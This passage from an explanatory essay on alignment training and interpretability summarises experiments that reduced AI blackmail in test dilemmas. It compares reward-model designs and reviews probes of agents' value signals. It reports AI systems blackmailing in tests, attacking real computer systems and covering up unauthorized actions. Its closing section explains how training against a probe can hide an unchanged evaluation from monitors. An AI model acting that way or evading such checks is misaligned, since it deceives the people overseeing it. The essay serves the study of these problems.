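They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and averaged the results of the three tests.

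| Examples used for training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the AI refusing to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also discussing its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

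The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the last figure as zero. Every response in the first set of dilemmas avoided the bad action, but training the model to copy them helped only a little. The researchers got the better responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to follow established rules, which they removed before training.

The advice was much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on advice matched the result of the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit, while training on dilemmas like the test did not improve results on held-out audits. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generalized poorly. It was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed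 anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Using advice as the subject does not explain the whole gain. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. Claude apparently did not rewrite the dilemma examples this way, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the situation from the effect of better-written reasons.

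In another set of experiments, the researchers trained the model to predict synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behaved well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. They included the character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions.

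Knowing what Claude is supposed to value did not make the model act fully as Claude. After this training, it answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

The researchers then trained several versions of a smaller model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for harmless behaviour, and the versions that had first been trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. But the rewards favoured the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so this was a fairly weak test of whether the earlier values would last.

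### How often alignment training carries over

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment of alignment training, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic and helped write *The Persona Selection Model*, also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

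The two Anthropic publications are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training on examples like the test, generalized badly, and they tried many datasets to find ones that did better. Lindsey's statement comes from an account of a team's priorities, so it has no success rate to compare with theirs, but it draws on seven more months of experience, including serious failures outside the tests. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* evidently did not solve the general problem.

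*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The problems were already well defined and easy to measure, which probably made them easier to fix. Anthropic also cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

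### Two ways to read a reward from one network

In all these experiments, the values and the policy shared a network. Developers can also train a language model to score responses, and in that case the location of the evaluation makes a measurable difference.

An *explicit reward model* adds a small scoring component to the network. The component reads the network's internal representation of a prompt and response, and outputs a number. An *implicit reward model* needs no extra component, because its score is how much more likely the response has become since training began. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the two as:

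$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *h* the internal representation and *u* a learned list of weights. π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and original models give the response, and β is a fixed scale. Both kinds of reward model can learn from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Direct preference optimization trains the policy itself as an implicit reward model. RLHF normally trains an explicit reward model first, then uses it to reward the policy.

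The implicit kind has a weakness that shows up even with one-word responses. Suppose a model has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", and has never trained on "Sure" or "Nope". Only the scores behind "Yes" and "No" change. The other two words lose probability in the same proportion because all the probabilities must add up to 100%. With β = 1, one possible result is:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
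|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 61.4% | 0.72 |
| No | 20% | 4.5% | −1.48 |
| Sure | 30% | 20.5% | −0.38 |
| Nope | 20% | 13.6% | −0.38 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen and now equals that of "Nope". An explicit model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if the network represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly. Razin and colleagues prove this difference for one-word responses when the internal representations stay fixed.

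The effect appeared in practice when every part of the network was trained. In a simple experiment, explicit and implicit models learned to prefer four sentences that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original sentences perfectly. On reworded versions, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

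The gap was smaller, and sometimes reversed, in more realistic tests with six language models. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better response first.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
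| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better with new wording, but the implicit models did about ten points better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A separate scoring component therefore does not protect against all unfamiliar conditions.

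They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model does worse because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but could not produce a single valid route.

Both kinds of reward model had the same data, training objective and starting network, so the training signal cannot explain the gap. They differed in how the reward was read from the network. But neither kind predicts the consequences of a response before scoring it, so the experiment does not compare a planner with cached values. The experiment also measures how well the models rank responses, which may not match how well a policy trained with them behaves.

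### Imitation, reward and content

Reward training has generalized better than imitation in some direct comparisons. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, although it made the responses less varied. In 2025 Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reward training improved performance under the new rules, while imitation made it worse. The models needed some imitation training first to produce answers in a usable form.

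A likely reason is that imitation teaches a model to reproduce particular answers, whereas reward lets it keep any method that works. But a program can check answers in the card game and not in ethical dilemmas, where a learned reward may be wrong about the cases that matter. Kutasov and colleagues had this problem when they used the preference model from their RLHF training to select examples of good behaviour. This worked even less well than the selection that had reduced misalignment only to 15%. The preference model was probably a poor judge of such dilemmas.

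The content of training has so far affected language models' values more clearly than whether the models learn from prediction or reward. Kutasov and colleagues report that the same prompts had similar effects in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, though they give no figures for the comparison. When they kept the training signal the same and changed only the responses, misaligned behaviour fell from 15% to 3%. In reinforcement learning, they also took chat exercises in which users made harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Including these exercises in training made the model improve faster on tests for blackmail and sabotage, although none of the exercises required it to act as an agent.

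The advantage of advice and stories is therefore poor evidence that values learned through prediction are inherently more robust than values learned through reward. Rewarding the same careful reasoning might have worked as well. A clearer test of the two sources would be to teach a model good values from documents and then reward it for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop such a model from learning to cheat.

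## Reading an agent's evaluations

Kutasov and colleagues judged their models' values by how the models behaved in tests. Tests cover only the situations somebody thinks of, so developers would also like to look inside an agent to see how it evaluates an option before it acts. Where the agent's evaluations come from partly determines what developers can find there.

### What one lever press can reveal

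Suppose the hungry animal presses the lever, and an observer can see every number that it stores or computes.

| What the animal uses | What the observer reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Lever 10, chain 6 | What the lever brings |
| Planner | The lever opens the left tray, which holds pellets worth 10; the chain opens the right tray, which holds sugar water worth 6 | Nothing that matters for this choice |
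| Successor representation | The lever leads to pellets and the chain to sugar water, now worth 10 and 6 | How each action leads there |
| Separate values for each need | Lever: food 10, drink 0. Chain: food 0, drink 6. Both needs have a weight of 1 | Which food and which drink |
| Policy alone | Lever 90%, chain 10% | Whether the animal evaluates anything |

The observer can use the planner's numbers to predict how the animal will respond to an illness or a swap of the trays, but would not know from the critic's numbers which changes to worry about.

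Reading these numbers helps only if they control the agent's choices. In CoinRun they did not. The critic gave the wall the highest value, but the actor ran through it. The animal's numbers are also labelled, whereas an observer of a neural network finds thousands of unlabelled numbers and first has to work out what they represent.

### What a critic responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to read the evaluations of a PPO agent they had trained on CoinRun. Since only the coin brought a reward, the critic's output was roughly the probability that the agent would finish the level. They used *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers the network's output, and grouped the layer's activity into a few features. Many of these features detected objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. For any picture,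 the researchers could then see which objects raised the critic's estimate and which lowered it.

This exposed some mistakes. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature.

To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The agent then hit a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature did what they thought. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent hit one in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found.

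Readable features appeared only when the agent had trained on many different levels. Two researchers rated the features of two networks for each number of training levels, and the table shows their average ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network has to learn general features, such as "buzzsaw", when it sees too many levels to memorize, though they call this hypothesis highly unproven. A network trained on 100 levels seemed instead to have used irrelevant background objects to memorize how many steps remained. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen.

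A readable feature can still have the wrong label. The coin in these levels was always at the end, so a feature that seems to detect coins may partly detect the wall beside them. Varied training levels make features easier to read, but they do not resolve an ambiguity present in every level.

### Plans inside an agent without a world model

Later researchers looked for plans as well as values. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward and had no separate world model. They trained *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, using learned weights. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would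 next push a box off it, if at all. These predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' weights to the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the one to start on. The agent took the long route in 56 to 99% of levels, depending on the layer and the type of level. When they added random weights instead, it did so in 4 to 34%.

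In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found an even simpler way to read the plans of an agent with the same design. Each of the agent's channels is a grid of numbers matching the board, and many channels mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. Changing the channels for the agent's moves changed its action in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% when they used an earlier probe. The earlier probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

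These channels also act somewhat like a value function. Activity spreads along possible routes from boxes and targets, obstacles weaken it, and the stronger of two competing routes suppresses the other. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a route did not reflect its length. The agent still favoured short routes because they usually connected a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Because the preference for short routes came from the timing of the process, someone who read only the strengths would have wrongly concluded that length did not affect the agent's choice.

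### Preference signals in language models

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a value signal in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly gave each model a choice of two tasks to do, then calculated the score for each task that best explained the choices. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activity as it finished reading a task. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It was still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics the probe had not trained on.

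The probe seemed to track more than the content of a task. It normally scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The order did not reverse for a comparison probe that used a separate network's representation of the same text. Adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activity on one task and subtracting it on the other changed which task Gemma chose. As the strength went from negative to positive, Gemma went from choosing the first task about 1% of the time to about 99%. Random directions had no effect.

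The same kind of intervention produced no comparable shift on Qwen, where the probe was more accurate. The Qwen probe also predicted almost nothing about the preferences of a version of the model fine-tuned to be sadistic. An inspector who checked only the original model could therefore have missed what the fine-tuned one preferred.

A direction that predicts preferences may represent something broader than preference. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, recorded Qwen2.5-14B's activity as it judged 175 statements about values, and found the direction along which the activity varied most. The activity's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision to support or oppose a statement. The same direction almost perfectly matched the one that separated true from false statements about the order of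 letters. Shifting the activity along it changed both kinds of judgement, and sometimes the stated reasons too. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that *i* comes before *h*. A high reading could therefore mean that the model agrees with a statement rather than wants the outcome it describes.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a direction in model activity that separated passages about pleasant states from passages about unpleasant ones. A model then read text about two zones with meaningless names, and the researchers pushed its activity along this direction only during the text about one zone. They stopped pushing before asking which zone the model preferred. The text was identical in every condition, so only the model's stored activity could differ. In five of seven models, this difference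 shifted the choice, and a stronger push shifted it more.

The effect was about the same size when the text described another person's visit, which suggests that the model had attached the value to the zone instead of remembering a state of its own. The value resembles the cached value of a lever because nothing visible in the conversation explained the preference. In one family of models, the effect was nearly absent after pretraining, small after supervised fine-tuning, and emerged mainly during direct preference optimization. Preference training apparently strengthened the link between this signal and choice.

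Some "value" signals have little to do with preferences. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used temporal-difference learning to train probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The probes needed fewer than 1% of the units in a layer. Setting the most important 1% to zero reduced one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while removing random units had almost no effect. In a test on one of those layers, recall of facts changed little. Like a critic trained on right answers, the probes estimate expected success, which can be high for a task the model would not choose. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the units they removed may just be those with unusually large activity.

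### How drift can pass for value

Neuroscientists looked for value signals long before this and found that correlations can be misleading. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum that encode the value of a particular action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) tested the standard method for identifying such neurons on simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, independently of the task. The method classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

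The method failed because learned values and neural firing can both change slowly. Suppose the lever's value climbs from 2 to 10 over 100 trials while a neuron's firing happens to drift upwards. A standard test treats the trials as 100 independent pieces of evidence for a connection, but they provide little more than one, that both went up. Using more trials does not solve this problem. Real neurons drift enough to cause it. When the researchers paired recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats with values from an unrelated simulation, 23% of the neurons passed the test.

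Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from other sessions. If the activity matches the other sessions just as well, the correlation is not evidence that the neuron encodes value. In recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. It also missed more of the simulated neurons that did encode a value, recognizing 29% of them compared with 42% for the standard method.

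They also simulated an agent that used reward to adjust its probability of choosing each action, without computing any values. Of the neurons that encoded this probability, 38% were misidentified as action-value neurons, because an action's probability rises and falls with the value that a researcher would calculate for it. An observer can therefore appear to find values in an agent that has only a policy.

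In a later reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain. Using three tests designed to allow for drift, they still found significant action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. When they compared sessions instead, they found these signals in fewer areas, but they argue that this test was too strict for their data. The reward probabilities had changed in similar patterns in every session, so one session's values often resembled another's.

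The reply makes it likely that many brain areas carry information about action values. Individual neurons are still hard to interpret, because most of the action-value neurons also encoded the overall value of the situation or the difference between the two action values, which served as a stand-in for policy. The missing action-value signal in the dorsolateral striatum would fit the theory that habits contain no values, but the analysis included only 123 neurons from that area.

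Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid some of these problems by using separate inputs and testing on new ones, as Gilg and colleagues did. But within a game, the chance of success usually rises towards the end, so researchers could mistake an internal count of steps for a value. Confusing value with policy is harder to avoid. A probe trained on choices may find a tendency to choose an option instead of an evaluation of it, and strengthening either one would change the choice.

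### Signals that are readable but unused

A network can also contain a real evaluation that does not affect its behaviour. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four language models play 144 simple games in which two players each choose between two actions. They calculated how strongly the payoffs favoured one action, assuming the opponent chose at random. In all four models, probes could detect which action this incentive favoured.

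The researchers then tested whether a model's choices followed its internal signal when that signal differed from the true incentive. Only the choices of the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 did so reliably. Its probability of choosing the action that game theory recommends rose by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation in the signal. The pretrained version showed no such relationship, although it contained the same information and made almost identical choices. Neither a probe nor a test of behaviour would have revealed this difference. Similarly, the orbitofrontal signals that Miller and colleagues recorded in rats reflected expected outcomes but seemed to serve learning rather than choice.

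Even when a network does use a concept, the best direction for detecting it may not be the best for changing it. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activity with and without the concept, and Σ describes how much the activity varies within each group, then in the ideal case the best linear probe is:

$$w_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Suppose a network represents food with two numbers. On average, the first is 2 higher for pellets than for sugar water, and the second is 1 higher. Within each food, the first has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. The probe weights each number by its difference divided by its variance, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the first and 1/0.25 = 4 for the second. Pushing the network along the probe's direction therefore changes mainly the second number, although the foods differ more in the first.

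Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They adjusted each push to have the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that changed behaviour best were closer to the simple difference in averages than the directions that detected the concept best. This may help explain why a very accurate probe can have little effect when researchers steer with it, though Gilg and colleagues suspect that Qwen's architecture also plays a part.

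Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer language models towards a different answer while they were still reasoning, which changed none of 400 answers. Because this was a check that the method worked at all, the paper draws no conclusion about whether the signal controls the answer. A later intervention greatly changed which answer the model was about to mention but had little effect on its eventual answer. Researchers therefore have to specify which behaviour a signal is supposed to control.

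### Whether a planner is easier to inspect

A planner keeps its predictions separate from its scores, so an inspector has a clear way to test it. If the inspector changes the predicted outcome from pellets to sugar water, the score should fall from 10 to 6, and the agent should choose according to the new score.

Inspecting a world model's predictions helps explain an agent's evaluations only if the inspector can read the predicted outcome. If a value-equivalent model such as MuZero's does not distinguish pellets from cheese, no probe can reveal which one the agent expects. A compressed model may contain the information in a form that nobody can interpret. An inspector can view Dreamer's predictions because its model reconstructs images, but an image of pellets does not show whether they are poisoned. And if the search is short and most of the score comes from a critic, the inspector has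 little more than a single number to read.

An agent without an explicit world model is not always harder to read. The Sokoban agent's plans were easy to find, partly because its internal grid matched the board. P-learning can extract a world model from the stored values of an agent with enough goals. Evaluation through a world model therefore has an advantage only when the predictions are readable and determine the agent's choice. Researchers could measure this advantage by training a planner and a PPO agent on the same CoinRun levels, then asking inspectors with equal access to both to predict what each would do once the coin moved.

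### Training against a readout

If developers train an agent until a probe of its evaluations gives the reading they want, they may change the reading without changing the evaluation. Suppose they want the animal to value pellets less, and penalize it whenever the probe reads a pellet's worth as more than 2. Training could lower the worth from 10 to 2. It could also leave the worth at 10 and change how the network represents it, so that the probe picks up only a fifth of the signal and reads 2. The penalty disappears in both cases, but in the second the animal still presses the lever. If the animal still earns reward for getting pellets, training will favour the second solution.

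A network could make such a change in many ways. After Hilton and colleagues disabled the buzzsaw feature they knew about, their agent could still detect many buzzsaws, and Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that all predicted the same preferences. Training against one of these directions could leave the others intact.

A reading can also lose its meaning without anyone training against it. In the two versions of Qwen2.5, post-training changed whether the incentive signal affected the choice, but the choices and the probe's accuracy stayed almost the same. Developers would therefore need to repeat their interventions after further training and keep some probes only for checking. Even these probes become less independent if developers keep retraining an agent until every probe gives the reading they want.
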